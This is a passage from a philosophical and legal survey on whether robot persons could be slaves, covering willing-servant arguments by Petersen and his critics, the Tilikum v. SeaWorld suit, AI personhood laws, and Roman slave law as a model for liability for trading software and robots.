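Birhane and van Dijk's claim that robots cannot be slaves is much harder to defend for every possible machine than for today's machines. Čapek's robots are made in a factory, yet they have nerves and organs. If a living body is what makes it possible to be a slave, they could be slaves even though they are manufactured. Birhane and van Dijk could answer that such creatures are living beings and therefore not robots. That would save the claim by narrowing the word "robot", but the company that sold the creatures would still be selling slaves.

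The argument that electronic robots cannot be slaves is also incomplete. Birhane and van Dijk explain why a living body and a social life matter to being human, but they do not prove that no machine could have the equivalent. They doubt that one could, but allow that they could be wrong. They also believe that animals belong in the category from which they exclude robots. If so, a being need not be human to be a slave, and the fact that nobody can dehumanise a robot does not settle whether somebody could enslave one.

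Their main worry is that debates about imaginary machines draw attention away from people AI systems are harming now. They may be right, but this is an argument about priorities, and a person could fully agree with it and still accept the conditional argument.

### Persons who feel nothing

People who worry about enslaving robots tend to assume that a robot could be enslaved only if it were sentient, meaning that some of its experiences felt good or bad to it. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a robot could be a person without having any experiences.

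Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens with deep religious and moral disagreements could live together under fair rules. He needed a definition of a person that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever they believed about souls or minds, so he defined persons as having two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine with no inner life could have both. It would then have claims on other people that did not depend on their permission.

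They do not think any current AI system qualifies. Language models can analyse moral questions well, they say, but do not act consistently on that understanding, and the idea that one could pursue a conception of the good over a lifetime, as a human being does, is still fanciful. They also do not expect the two powers to appear by accident, and think engineers would probably have to build them in.

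If their argument is sound, Bryson's measures against suffering are not enough, because a robot built to feel no pain could still be a person when its builder sells it.

Many people will doubt that anyone could wrong a robot that feels nothing, since it has no point of view from which losing its freedom could be worse. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that sentience poorly explains what people owe even to each other. They argue that someone whose feelings are unusually faint is not a lesser citizen, and that a state would insult people by testing their inner lives before granting them rights. They add that nobody could pass such a test beyond dispute, because there is no agreed way to demonstrate sentience.

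This reply works well against ranking persons by how much they feel. It works less well against a rule that persons must feel something, however little, because almost everyone would say that all human beings do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that feeling no more than a shrimp does could hardly make the difference between a citizen and a thing. That is a good reason to doubt that feeling is the whole basis of personhood, but feeling could still be a necessary part. They also think that people can reasonably attribute the two powers on the basis of behaviour alone, which raises a practical difficulty because a manufacturer might train a robot to produce the right behaviour so that customers would pay more for it.

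Memory resets matter in their account because they think a person has to persist, with commitments that hold over time. They are not sure that "momentary personhood" is coherent. A company that wiped its robots' memories every night might therefore prevent them from becoming persons. If a robot was already a person, the same reset might end that person's life, or only interrupt it if the company kept a backup.

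### Not building them, or not owning them

Anyone who accepts the conditional argument and does not want to hold slaves can either refuse to build robot persons or build them and give up owning them.

Bryson's design rule and part of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a range of political and civil organisations endorsed in 2026, are both versions of the first course. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that the declaration opposes both legal personhood for AI systems and the design of systems that would deserve personhood. The drawback is that some unpleasant jobs may require humanlike intelligence, and people would have to go on doing them. Builders would also need to know which features to avoid, and if sentience and the two moral powers could each give a robot moral claims, they would have to check for both.

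Giving up ownership would make the second premise false, but it is hard to see who would pay for the robots, because a company could not sell a robot person and a household could not stop one from leaving. The company might ask the robot to work off the cost of its manufacture, but that would look like debt bondage, which the United Nations' 1956 convention also requires states to abolish. A maker of robot persons might have to pay for them without being owed any labour in return, as parents do when they raise children, and few companies would accept those terms.

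Freedom for robots also raises questions that human emancipation never did. An artificial person might copy itself, merge the copies, or restore an earlier version, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no clear answer to how many votes it should then have. They reject simply giving such persons the rights that humans have now. They want new principles of justice for a society of humans and artificial persons, but say they do not know what the institutions would be.

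Until somebody works this out, it is better not to build robot persons, because a company that waits can still build one later, but it cannot undo building one without destroying someone. Some companies may prefer to build robots that want to serve, but a robot's willingness would not by itself remove any of its owner's powers.

### Five orcas and the Thirteenth Amendment

A United States court has considered whether animals can be slaves. In October 2011, the animal-rights organisation PETA and five individuals sued SeaWorld on behalf of five orcas captured in the wild: Tilikum, Katina, Corky, Kasatka and Ulises. According to the opinion in *Tilikum et al v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2012), they asked the court to declare that SeaWorld was holding the orcas in violation of the Thirteenth Amendment, which has prohibited slavery and involuntary servitude since 1865.

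The Thirteenth Amendment does not say who can be a slave. Kerr, Bernstein and colleagues, who include one of the lawyers for the orcas in the suit against SeaWorld, argue that it therefore outlaws the practices of slavery whatever the victim's species. The orcas had a stronger case than any robot on the market. People had captured them and taken them from their family groups, and SeaWorld then controlled where they lived and profited from their performances.

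Judge Jeffrey Miller dismissed the suit in February 2012, ruling that slavery and involuntary servitude are "uniquely human activities" as people have used those terms historically and today (Battuello, 2012, *Can Animals Be Slaves?*). He also thought the amendment's exception for punishment of crime suggested that it concerns persons, since courts convict only persons. According to the ABA Journal, PETA had conceded "in the main" that the amendment applies only to persons, but argued that constitutional principles had expanded with changing times. Miller thought this might be true of some clauses, but not of an amendment whose single purpose was to abolish slavery.

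PETA's *‘Tilikum v. SeaWorld’ Case Summary* objects that Miller's reasoning did not address the allegation that SeaWorld was enslaving the orcas. That seems accurate, but once he had decided that only humans could bring such a claim, he did not need to examine what SeaWorld did to the orcas.

A robot's claim would fail as the orcas' did if another court adopted Miller's reasoning. He treated "human beings" and "persons" as the same group. The distinction did not affect the orca case, but it would be decisive for a robot that was a person without being human, which he did not have to consider. Other courts are also free to disagree, because a federal district court's ruling does not bind them.

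The law professor Lawrence Solum had taken up the question of AI and personhood twenty years earlier, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He called the question theoretical because no program of the time had capacities that would justify a serious judicial inquiry. In the first of his two thought experiments, as *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* recounts, he asked what the law might require before it let an AI serve as an independent trustee. In the second, an AI claims the rights of a person under the Constitution.

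A trustee has to manage money competently and answer for mistakes. A legislature could let an AI do this while somebody still owned it, much as Roman masters let slaves run businesses. But if a court recognised an AI as a constitutional person, that would threaten ownership, because the AI's lawyer could cite the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery against its owner.

Some American legislators have tried to prevent robots from becoming legal persons. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho passed the country's first law against AI personhood in July 2022. The same law denied personhood to animals and inanimate objects. Idaho representative Tammy Nichols explained that "[w]e don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." Utah followed in 2024, and about a dozen states have considered such bills since 2022. These laws can stop a state from treating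 a robot as a legal person, but a state cannot decide what the federal Constitution means, and no legislature can decide whether a robot is a person in the ethical sense.

### Would owning advanced AI weaken the ban on slavery?

Alexander and colleagues think that a blanket refusal to grant AI legal personhood may eventually cause trouble for the law. They ask which classification would keep the law coherent, without assuming that AI systems will ever be sentient. They favour treating the systems of 2025 as objects. Personhood would cause more confusion, since a company can copy, update or merge a model, and nobody could say which version was the person. They expect the balance to change for some future systems with near-human abilities, and they give slavery as one of their reasons.

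Alexander and colleagues point to the contradictions in American slave law. Masters could sell people as property, yet politicians had to decide whether to count the same people when allocating seats in Congress. States that had abolished slavery clashed with states that demanded the return of people who had escaped. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom because he had lived where slavery was illegal. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against him and held that even free black people were not citizens, although many had been voting in free states for years. Alexander and colleagues think this decision deepened the confusion and contributed to the Civil War.

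Ownership of humanlike AI, they argue, could reopen that dispute and strain the absolute prohibition of slavery in international law. For example, a traveller might buy a robot in Utah, where the law still treated it as an object, and take it to a country that recognised robots of that kind as persons. A court there would then have to decide whether to return the robot to him, a problem similar to the one in Dred Scott's case.

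Giving robots the kind of legal personhood that companies have would not stop people from owning them. Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons whom the law creates, such as corporations, from persons whom it recognises, such as human beings. A legislature can dissolve a corporation or take away its rights. Freedom from slavery belongs to recognised persons, who have it because of what they are. A robot with its own company could sign contracts through that company, but somebody could still own both the robot and the company.

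The parallel with American history has limits. American law contradicted itself because legislators and judges tried to treat people as goods, while those people continued to act as people do. A law that classes every robot as an object will face the same difficulty only if some robots come to act in the same way. The contradictions were also not what made slavery wrong, since a state that applied property law consistently to enslaved people would have wronged them just as badly.

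The international ban on slavery might not need rewriting to cover robots. The 1926 definition of slavery refers to "a person", so it could apply to a robot as soon as courts accepted that the robot was a person. Until then, the ban would not protect the robot, and owners would have a financial reason to argue that their robots were only machines.

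## Whether a robot built to want its work can be a slave

Suppose a company builds a laundry robot that is a person in the ethical sense, with a mind as capable as its customers'. Nobody threatens the robot. It loves doing laundry and would be unhappy without any to do. Many people would feel uneasy about such a robot, but it is hard to say what is wrong if it is doing exactly what it wants.

Bryson would advise the company not to build it, but the philosopher Steve Petersen thinks the company may go ahead. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he reported that everyone who had written on the subject thought using robot persons as servants would be a new form of slavery, and he argued that it need not be.

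### A love of clean laundry

Petersen agrees that enslaving a person is wrong, whether the person has a body of flesh or of metal. He denies that the laundry robot is a slave:

1. A person is a slave only if someone forces that person to work against their will.
2. Engineers could design a robot person from the start so that it wants to do a particular kind of work.
3. A robot that does the work it wants to do is not working against its will.
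4. Therefore, a robot person could serve people without being a slave.

He thinks engineers could do this because intelligence is roughly the ability to adapt in pursuit of goals, whatever those goals are. They could make the look and smell of fresh laundry as rewarding to a robot as an orgasm is to a human. He considers this no more arbitrary than the human taste for dried leaves in hot water. He also points to retrievers, which people have bred to love fetching. Nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick, and he thinks the same would be true of a much cleverer dog that still loved to fetch.

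The argument depends on the robot having its desires from the start. Petersen says it would plainly be wrong to replace the desires of an existing person, human or robot, with servile ones they would have rejected. A company that sold a robot with other interests and later updated it to love laundry would be doing what he condemns.

Petersen also thinks that people would have duties to a robot built to love doing laundry. The robot might reason its way out of that love, though this could be as hard as giving up food is for a human. If it did, anyone who made it keep washing would be a slaveholder. If the world ran out of dirty laundry, people would have to help the robot. In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen suggests dirtying some clothes for it unnecessarily.

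John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, bases the argument on a simpler idea, that because satisfying a person's deepest desires is not wrong, it is not wrong to create an artificial person whose deepest desire is to serve. But a critic could accept satisfying a desire that someone already has and still object to installing it. Danaher finds the argument "somewhat appealing" but calls the robots "robot slaves", a description Petersen rejects.

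### Desires that nobody chose

One objection is that the robot loves laundry only because its manufacturer wanted it to. Petersen replies that nobody chooses their first desires. Evolution gave humans a liking for food and sex, and people still count as free when they act on it.

Petersen develops this reply with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to any specification at the push of a button. One button makes an ordinary human baby. Others make people who are never tempted by tobacco, who love mathematics, who enjoy helping others above all else, or who love doing laundry. The machine can also make a robot version of each. Petersen asks at what point pressing a button becomes wrong, and finds no good place to draw the line.

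He then imagines that natural selection produces humans in the distant future with a much stronger love of art or science. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them. If the evolved human is free and the copy is not, then whether each is free depends entirely on how they came into existence, which he finds hard to believe.

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Petersen answers that a customer uses a shopkeeper as a means of getting groceries but does not wrong him, because the shopkeeper has his own ends in making the sale. The laundry robot also has its own end, clean laundry.

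Petersen replies to the charge of harm by arguing that the company has not made the laundry robot worse off. If the company had built a robot that loved sculpture instead, that would have been a different person, and the laundry robot would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Petersen admits that it leads to strange results. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises Rumpelstiltskin her first child. Without that promise she would never have married the king and that child would not have been born, so the promise seems not to have harmed the child.

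He therefore accepts that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one, because another act would have brought a better life into the world. On this view, it might be wrong to build the laundry robot instead of the sculptor. But a company that builds both has only added a contented life to the world. If adding a contented but limited life were wrong, he argues, people ought to stop animals from breeding.

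This reply is a defence of building the robot, but not of what people do to it afterwards. Once the robot exists, selling or resetting it can leave it worse off than it would otherwise have been.

Petersen spends most of the 2007 paper on a different objection. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state breeds and conditions a caste of humans, the Deltas, to embrace menial labour. The objection is that if this is wrong, so is building the laundry robot. Petersen also feels that treating humans this way is wrong, but argues that each explanation of why either fails or does not apply to robots. For example, a follower of Aristotle could say that engineers must not divert humans from their natural way of flourishing, but robots have no natural way of living to be diverted from.

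He is not entirely convinced by his own case and admits he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy here". He warns that intelligent people once thought they had good reasons for human slavery too. Because manufacturers would have a strong incentive to believe his argument, he wants a wide margin for error.

### The contented slave

The weakest part of Petersen's argument is the claim that slaves necessarily work against their will. A man whose master bought him at an auction and has never struck him may like the work and never have thought of leaving. He is still a slave, because his master can sell him at any time.

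None of the definitions of slavery discussed earlier depends on whether the slave wants to work. Petersen describes something closer to forced labour. In many societies, poor people sold themselves into slavery to escape debt or hunger, and they were still slaves even though they had consented.

Accounts of contented slaves are hard to trust, because slaveholders had strong reason to claim that the people they owned were happy. Frederick Douglass wrote that to make a slave contented, a master had to make him thoughtless and destroy his power of reason as far as possible. Petersen's robot is supposed to be contented and still able to think. If engineers could build it, its contentment would be more genuine than any Douglass saw, but its owner could still sell it.

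The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers an explanation of why contentment is not enough. He is the best-known modern defender of the "republican" view of freedom, which he traces back to ancient Rome. On this view, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them and they have no control over how that person uses it, a condition Pettit calls domination. He holds that a kind master dominates his slave as much as a cruel one does, since in both cases the slave gets only what the master allows. On the more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, so a slave whose master never interferes is free in practice.

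Pettit illustrates the point with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald Helmer dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes. But the law and customs of the time give him authority over her, so even when she does as she likes, she does so with his permission.

He also takes up an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If freedom meant only that nothing stopped people from doing what they wanted, prisoners could free themselves by losing the wish to leave. Berlin thought this absurd, since the door would still be locked. A manufacturer that built a robot to want its work would be shaping the robot's wishes in advance to suit its confinement. Unlike Berlin's prisoner, the robot would never have wanted to leave, so it would have given nothing up, but it would still be unable to leave.

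Suppose a family owns the laundry robot the way people can own a NEO. The family and the robot both want it to do the washing, so they have nothing to argue about today. Next year the family might sell it to someone who sends all their washing out, or the manufacturer might turn it into a gardener. On Pettit's view, the robot is already unfree because it could do nothing about either decision.

The owner's power to reset the robot is especially troubling because the robot's contentment is weak evidence that it is willing if the owner can alter that contentment. If the robot grew tired of laundry on Tuesday and its owner restored Monday's backup, on Wednesday it would sincerely tell visitors that it had never wanted to do anything else.

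### A right to quit

Petersen would not defend this family. In the 2007 paper he writes that he is strongly inclined to think that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of, and that a robot servant is free to leave if it decides to. His argument therefore supports having robot servants only if nobody owns them, which would rule out selling such robots the way 1X sells NEO.

He suggests that people could commission a robot without owning it, much as parents pay an obstetrician to deliver a baby. They would have no legal claim on its work, but the more it loved doing laundry, the less they would need one. This partly answers the worry that no customer would pay for a robot that could leave. It also means that the manufacturer's design would keep the robot in the household, as property law kept slaves with slaveholders.

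A right to quit would make a great difference if the robot could actually use it. The law would have to stop the family from selling or resetting the robot, and stop anyone from bringing it back. The robot would also need electricity, spare parts and software from someone other than the people it was leaving. Writers in the republican tradition have long argued that workers who may resign but would then starve are still in their employer's power, and a robot that only its manufacturer could repair would be in much the same position.

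A robot with all these protections would not be a slave under any of the definitions above. The right to quit matters even for a robot that wants to stay, because it protects the robot if it changes its mind. Until then, it means that the robot stays because of its own desires and not because the family holds a title to it. The remaining complaint is about the people who gave it those desires.

### A nanny for Jack and Jill

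In 2006, the philosopher Mark Walker described an imaginary robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000. The manufacturer programs each one to care above all about looking after particular children, such as a customer's own. Once activated, it hurries to the customer's house and begs to look after them. According to the passages that Petersen quotes, Walker thinks the manufacturer has made a "happy slave" by robbing the nanny of its autonomy, the ability to choose a life plan and carry it out.

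The word "robbing" is not quite right, because the nanny never had another plan. Petersen replies that the nanny is as free as a robot with an equally strong love of sculpture. That answers an objection to strong desires in general, but Walker may have a better point about how much the manufacturer has decided for the nanny. Children inherit appetites from their parents but spend years working out what to do with their lives, whereas the nanny's life plan is complete before it has met anyone, including the names of the children it will look after.

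Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) give a more extreme example. Sun Probe is a conscious, intelligent scientific instrument whose designers have made it want to dive into the Sun and send back data until it dissolves. It expects immense pleasure from this and believes the mission expresses its deepest values. According to Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect and is therefore wrong to create. They also want designers to leave such beings room to reflect on their values and change them.

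They object to how little the robot values itself, so the objection would not apply to every willing servant. A laundry robot that ran into a burning house to save a shirt would lack self-respect in their sense, but one that loved laundry and refused to risk its life for it might not. Petersen could accept this, since he also thinks it would be wrong to build a robot that craved tasks dangerous to it.

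In 2019 the philosopher Bartek Chomanski argued that the wrong in building willing servants lies in the designers' character. He granted that such servants might be autonomous on some accounts and that building them might do more good than harm. But he thought their designers would be manipulative, which he treated as a vice in Aristotle's sense, because they would be arranging another person's desires to suit themselves. The non-identity problem does not answer this objection, because a person can be manipulative without leaving anyone worse off.

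Parents also try to shape their children's desires for their own reasons, as when farmers hope that a daughter will take over the farm. Most people would not call this manipulative unless the parents left her no real chance of wanting anything else. Chomanski's objection therefore seems strongest against designers who make the desire to serve so powerful that the robot will almost certainly never give it up, and customers would pay most for such robots.

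### A servant with no other desires

Bales (2024) gives the most thorough reply to Petersen in *Against Willing Servitude*. He grants nearly all of Petersen's assumptions, imagining AI servants that are happy in their work, never have to do anything immoral and may leave whenever they like, and whose makers have not overwritten any earlier desires. Walker had objected to owning and forcing such servants, but Bales thinks this misses the main problem, because they would serve even if nobody owned or forced them. He argues that creating willing servants would still impair their autonomy.

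Part of his case is that the servants have no desires unconnected with their service. They want to vacuum only because some human wants a clean floor. He compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though even she keeps some preferences of her own. The humans do not organise their lives around the servants in return.

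Bales's point about derived desires does not quite fit Petersen's robot, which loves laundry for its own sake. Bales notes that a labrador often wants to keep fetching after its owner has had enough, so he does not count its desires as merely derived from human ones. A robot that rewashed clean sheets for pleasure after the family had asked it to stop would have the same kind of independence. Bales distinguishes wanting to serve from wanting to do a task that happens to serve someone, and he applies his point only to the first.

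His other argument does apply to the laundry robot. He thinks people's autonomy depends on how they came to have their desires, and uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her and makes her just like Ann. Both now work equally hard for the same reasons, but only Ann seems autonomous. If so, Petersen is wrong to assume that two people who are now alike in every respect must be equally free.

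But the dean overwrote values that Beth already had, which Petersen also condemns. The example shows that history can matter, but not that the laundry robot has the wrong kind of history. To extend the objection to the robot, Bales suggests that makers disrespect a person's agency when they direct it entirely towards their own desires, as though the person were a tool. People who accept this will find the robot's origins troubling even though it lost nothing, while others will probably side with Petersen. I see no example in the literature that would force either side to change its view.

 

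Bales also rejects the defence that the servants would otherwise not exist. He argues that some acts are wrong even though they leave nobody worse off, as when a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier. He adds Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn the couple even if the child's life were better than no life at all.

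The woman in the restaurant example already had a preference, so her case differs from the creation of a robot. The case of Kavka's couple is closer, though Petersen could say that the couple act wrongly because they condemn the child to forced work. Their case still shows that a manufacturer cannot excuse everything it has planned for a robot by saying that the robot would not exist without the plan. Bales claims only that makers have strong moral reasons not to build willing servants, and that other considerations might outweigh those reasons.

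### Emma's consent

Petersen and Bales both assume that engineers can give a robot its desires as it comes into existence. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad doubt that this could be done with a mind like a human's. In their story, set in 2080, the company OpenMind builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. The company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think clearly, and then begins to work on her values.

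OpenMind tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, then watches what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, changes her settings and tests her again. It makes her feel fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it, and makes her averse to reflecting on her own values. One phase of this lasts just under two years, which Emma experiences as about ten million years. The company finds that she is most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

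Emma might say she is delighted to do customers' taxes by the time they can hire her. Bradley and Saad argue that the company is still exploiting her, because she is completely under its control and it produced her delight by deceiving her and making her suffer. Paying her would be better, but it would not make the terms fair, since she has had no adequate chance to look for other work and cannot readily use the money.

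They see several difficulties in relying on her consent. The company would have needed her consent before the training, but the training is what produced it. Consent also has to be informed, and the training depends on deceiving her. Because the treatment is not mainly for her benefit, the standard of proof should be high, as it is for someone who offers a kidney to a stranger. Her mind also changes so much during training that her agreement at one stage does not guarantee that she would agree at the next.

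Petersen's principle does not cover Emma, because OpenMind changes the desires of somebody who already exists. A real manufacturer's robots might resemble either Emma or the products of the Person-o-Matic, depending on when they became persons. If a robot became a person only after its training, the manufacturer could say that it had never altered anyone's desires. If the robot became a person halfway through, the rest of the training would be the kind of manipulation that Petersen calls wrong. Nobody knows how to tell when a robot becomes a person, so a company that trains its robots cannot assume that his argument applies to them.

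Bradley and Saad do not present Emma as a prediction, and her brain-like design makes her interests easier to believe in than those of a robot with a very different mind. They extend the argument to advanced successors of today's AI models by lowering the standard of proof. They say that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's would mean that treating her this way requires a justification.

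### What good treatment and freedom would change

The objections differ in what would answer them. In the table, "well treated" means the robot is happy and its owner is kind. "Free" means nobody owns the robot, and it can leave and support itself.

| Objection | Well treated but owned | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit: someone has unchecked power over it | Remains | Answered |
| Walker: it has no life plan of its own | Remains | Remains, though it could adopt another plan |
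| Schwitzgebel and Garza: it lacks self-respect | Remains if it would sacrifice itself for trifles | Remains if it would sacrifice itself for trifles |
| Chomanski: its designers were manipulative | Remains | Remains |
| Bales: its makers impaired its autonomy | Remains | Remains |
| Bradley and Saad: others exploit its labour | Remains | Weaker, since it could refuse or bargain |
| Bradley and Saad: its makers manufactured its consent | Remains | Remains |

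Treating the robot kindly does not by itself meet any of these objections. Freeing it would meet Pettit's, which is the only one that gives a reason to call the robot a slave. A robot person that loved its work would therefore be a slave if somebody owned it. If it were truly free, it would not be a slave, although its makers might still have wronged it. Calling both robots slaves would hide the fact that a legislature could free the owned one by changing the law but could not change how the free one was made.

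Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that building willing servants should not generally be a crime, even if it is immoral. He imagines a professor who wants an heir to his research and steers a trusting student into graduate school by not mentioning other careers that would suit her. The professor acts badly, but locking him in a closet for it would be an overreaction, and Chomanski thinks punishment by the state would be too. He makes a possible exception for extremely servile robots.

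He accepts that force might be justified if the professor slipped the student a mind-control pill. But he thinks building a servant is different, because the pill overrides values the student already has, while a robot has none until its makers program it. By that reasoning, OpenMind's treatment of Emma looks much more like the pill than like bad career advice. His argument is about making robot persons, not owning them, so a legislature could accept it and still forbid anyone to sell a willing robot person or reset it against its will.

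## Roman slave law as a model for robot liability

If a delivery robot injures a cyclist, somebody has to pay for the injuries, whether or not the robot is a person or enjoys its work. The robot has no money, so some lawyers have looked to the Roman law of slavery to work out who should pay. Roman slaves could not legally own anything either, but they ran businesses, made contracts and sometimes injured people.

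The technology lawyer Andrew Katz (2008), in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, proposed adapting one of the Roman rules to software that buys and sells by itself. He thinks the Romans found a workable way to decide who pays, and that parts of it might work again. He does not claim that such software is a slave in any moral sense.

### Property that could make a contract

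According to Katz, slaves carried out most of Rome's trade, working as shopkeepers, merchants, bankers and estate managers. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, date the legal problem to the period after the second century BC. By then, conquest had brought many more slaves to Rome, and heads of households were handing business over to them. A master could not supervise a slave trading in a distant port, and a slave who needed constant supervision would have saved him little work.

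At first, a slave's contracts could benefit his master but not bind him. If a slave bought grain on credit, the master owned the grain. The seller could not sue the master, who had made no contract, or the slave, who could not appear in court. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021) explains that jurists eventually accepted that the slave owed the money under natural law, but no court would make him pay it. Sellers became reluctant to deal with slaves, which hurt the masters too.

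The praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, gradually gave these sellers several ways to sue the master. How much they could recover depended on what the master had authorised, what he knew and what he had gained. The rules appear in Book IV of the *Institutes*, a law textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533.

### What the master owed on a contract

A master could let his slave manage a fund, the *peculium*. It might contain money, land, debts owed by others, or even other slaves with their own funds. All of it still legally belonged to the master. If the slave made a contract without the master's consent, the other party could sue the master for up to the value of the fund. Katz adds that this applied even if the master had forbidden the contract.

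The fund gave people who dealt with the slave only limited security. The jurist Pomponius, translated in Scott (1932), *The Digest or Pandects*, says that a master could increase the fund, reduce it or take it away. The judge also subtracted whatever the slave owed the master before working out what was left for anyone else, because the jurists reasoned that a careful master would already have collected what he was owed. A master who emptied the fund fraudulently was still liable, but an outsider had no easy way to find out what it contained.

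A master who had gained from the deal owed more. *Book IV* gives the example of a slave who borrows ten aurei (gold coins) from Titius, uses five to pay one of his master's creditors, and spends the other five on something else. The master owes Titius the first five in full, but owes the rest only as far as the fund will cover it. Money spent on repairing the master's house or buying grain for his other slaves would also count as a gain to him.

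If a master knew that his slave was trading with the fund, he lost his right to collect first and had to share the trading assets with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. This applied only to the part of the fund that the slave had put into the business.

A master who appointed a slave to manage a shop or captain a ship was fully liable for any debt the slave ran up in that job. He was also fully liable if he had told the slave to make a particular contract, since the other party was relying on the master's credit. The appointment limited what the slave could do in his master's name, so a slave appointed to sell oil would not bind his master by buying a ship. The praetor applied the same rule to free managers.

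Suppose a slave buys grain on credit for 100 aurei and cannot pay. His fund is worth 70 aurei, all of it invested in the grain trade, and he owes his master 20. The grain dealer is the only other creditor.

| What the dealer can prove | Calculation | Dealer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The slave had a fund | 70 less the 20 owed to the master | 50 |
| The master knew the slave was trading with it | 70 shared between claims of 100 and 20 | About 58 |
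| The master's household ate 30 aurei's worth of the grain | 30 in full, plus 50 from the fund | 80 |
| The master had appointed the slave to run the grain business | The whole debt | 100 |

The dealer therefore loses anywhere from nothing to half of what he is owed, although the slave makes the same purchase each time. *Book IV* remarks that a creditor who could claim the full amount would be very foolish to claim from the fund instead.

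### Paying with the slave

The praetor's remedies for unpaid contracts did not cover theft, robbery, damage to property or outrage. If a slave committed one of these wrongs, the victim could bring a noxal action against the master. A master who lost could pay the damages or hand over the slave. *Book IV* explains that it would be unjust for a slave's misdeed to cost his master more than the slave himself.

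Suppose a slave worth 20 aurei burns down a neighbour's barn, and the judge sets the damages at 50. A master who thinks only about money will hand over the slave instead of paying, and lose 20. The neighbour gets a slave worth 20 and bears the remaining loss of 30. If the damages were 15, the master would pay them and keep the slave. The master never has to lose more than the slave is worth, and the victim bears whatever damage exceeds that value.

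The victim's claim followed the slave. If the master sold him, the buyer became liable, and if the master freed him, the freedman became liable himself. A slave whose master had handed him over to the victim could raise the money to compensate the victim in full and then ask the praetor for his freedom, even if the victim objected. The rules on freeing slaves depended on the wrongdoer being able to find money and take responsibility once he was free, and a robot given to a victim in place of compensation can do neither.

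### A registered fund for a robot

Katz was interested in trading software because its mistakes could bind people who had not approved them. An exchange can deal with this by having every member sign an agreement on who pays when a program goes wrong. Katz objected that this keeps out people who have not joined, and he wanted programs to be able to trade with strangers, as Roman slaves did.

His solution is a public register that would give each program an identity others could check and list its owner, the size of its fund and any existing claims that might use up part of it. A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund. At first the owner might have to deposit the full amount, but once the program had a track record, an annual premium could replace some of the deposit. The owner of a registered program would be liable only up to the size of the fund, while the owner of an unregistered one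 would probably be liable for everything it did.

Katz's scheme would correct the main weakness of the Roman fund. Katz wondered what had stopped a master from taking the money back before a creditor won his case. Judging by the passages Scott translates, only the rule against fraud did. Under Katz's scheme, the fund would be ring-fenced so that the owner could not take the money back, and a supplier could check the balance before agreeing to a sale.

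Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, developed a similar idea called the "digital peculium". In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), he described the Roman fund as a kind of early limited liability company. A robot could have such a fund without being a legal person, as a Roman slave could.

Suppose a bakery registers a purchasing program with a fund of €10,000, and the program mistakenly orders €16,000 of flour. The bakery uses €4,000 of it before anyone notices, and the rest spoils. Under the Roman rules for a slave trading without authority, the bakery would pay for the €4,000 of flour it used and €10,000 of the remaining €12,000, so the mill would lose €2,000. Katz describes the Roman rule that owners must pay for what they gained, but does not include it in his scheme. Without it, the mill could recover only the €10,000 in the fund and would lose €6,000.

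But the bakery has given the program the job of ordering its flour, so the program looks more like a slave whose master has appointed him to run a shop. By that comparison, the bakery owes the full €16,000. Most robots that businesses use will have a job of this kind, so Roman law is weaker support for limited liability than its admirers suggest.

Heine and Quintavalla similarly object that scholars have concentrated on the fund and neglected the other Roman remedies. They would vary the rule with the robot's task. An owner might be fully liable for the work a robot was supposed to do, while liability for anything else might shift to the robot's maker or programmer. If a surgeon and a robot work so closely that nobody can tell which caused a mistake, the robot's owner would pay because the owner profits from the partnership. If several companies' pricing programs colluded, the companies might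 all have to pay into a pool to compensate the customers they had overcharged.

This variety is probably the most useful lesson from Roman law. The suggestion about unauthorised work needs more detail, because if the maker was not at fault, the victim might have nobody to sue.

The rule that let an owner hand over the wrongdoer instead of paying is much harder to adapt. Suppose a delivery robot worth €5,000 injures a cyclist, causing €40,000 in losses. If the owner handed over the robot, the cyclist would still lose at least €35,000, and the robot might not run without its maker's software. With a registered fund of €10,000, the cyclist would still lose €30,000. Katz mentions only in a footnote that a victim might take ownership of the robot, and he calls the Roman rule blunt because a slave's value had nothing to do with the harm the slave caused.

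### Electronic persons

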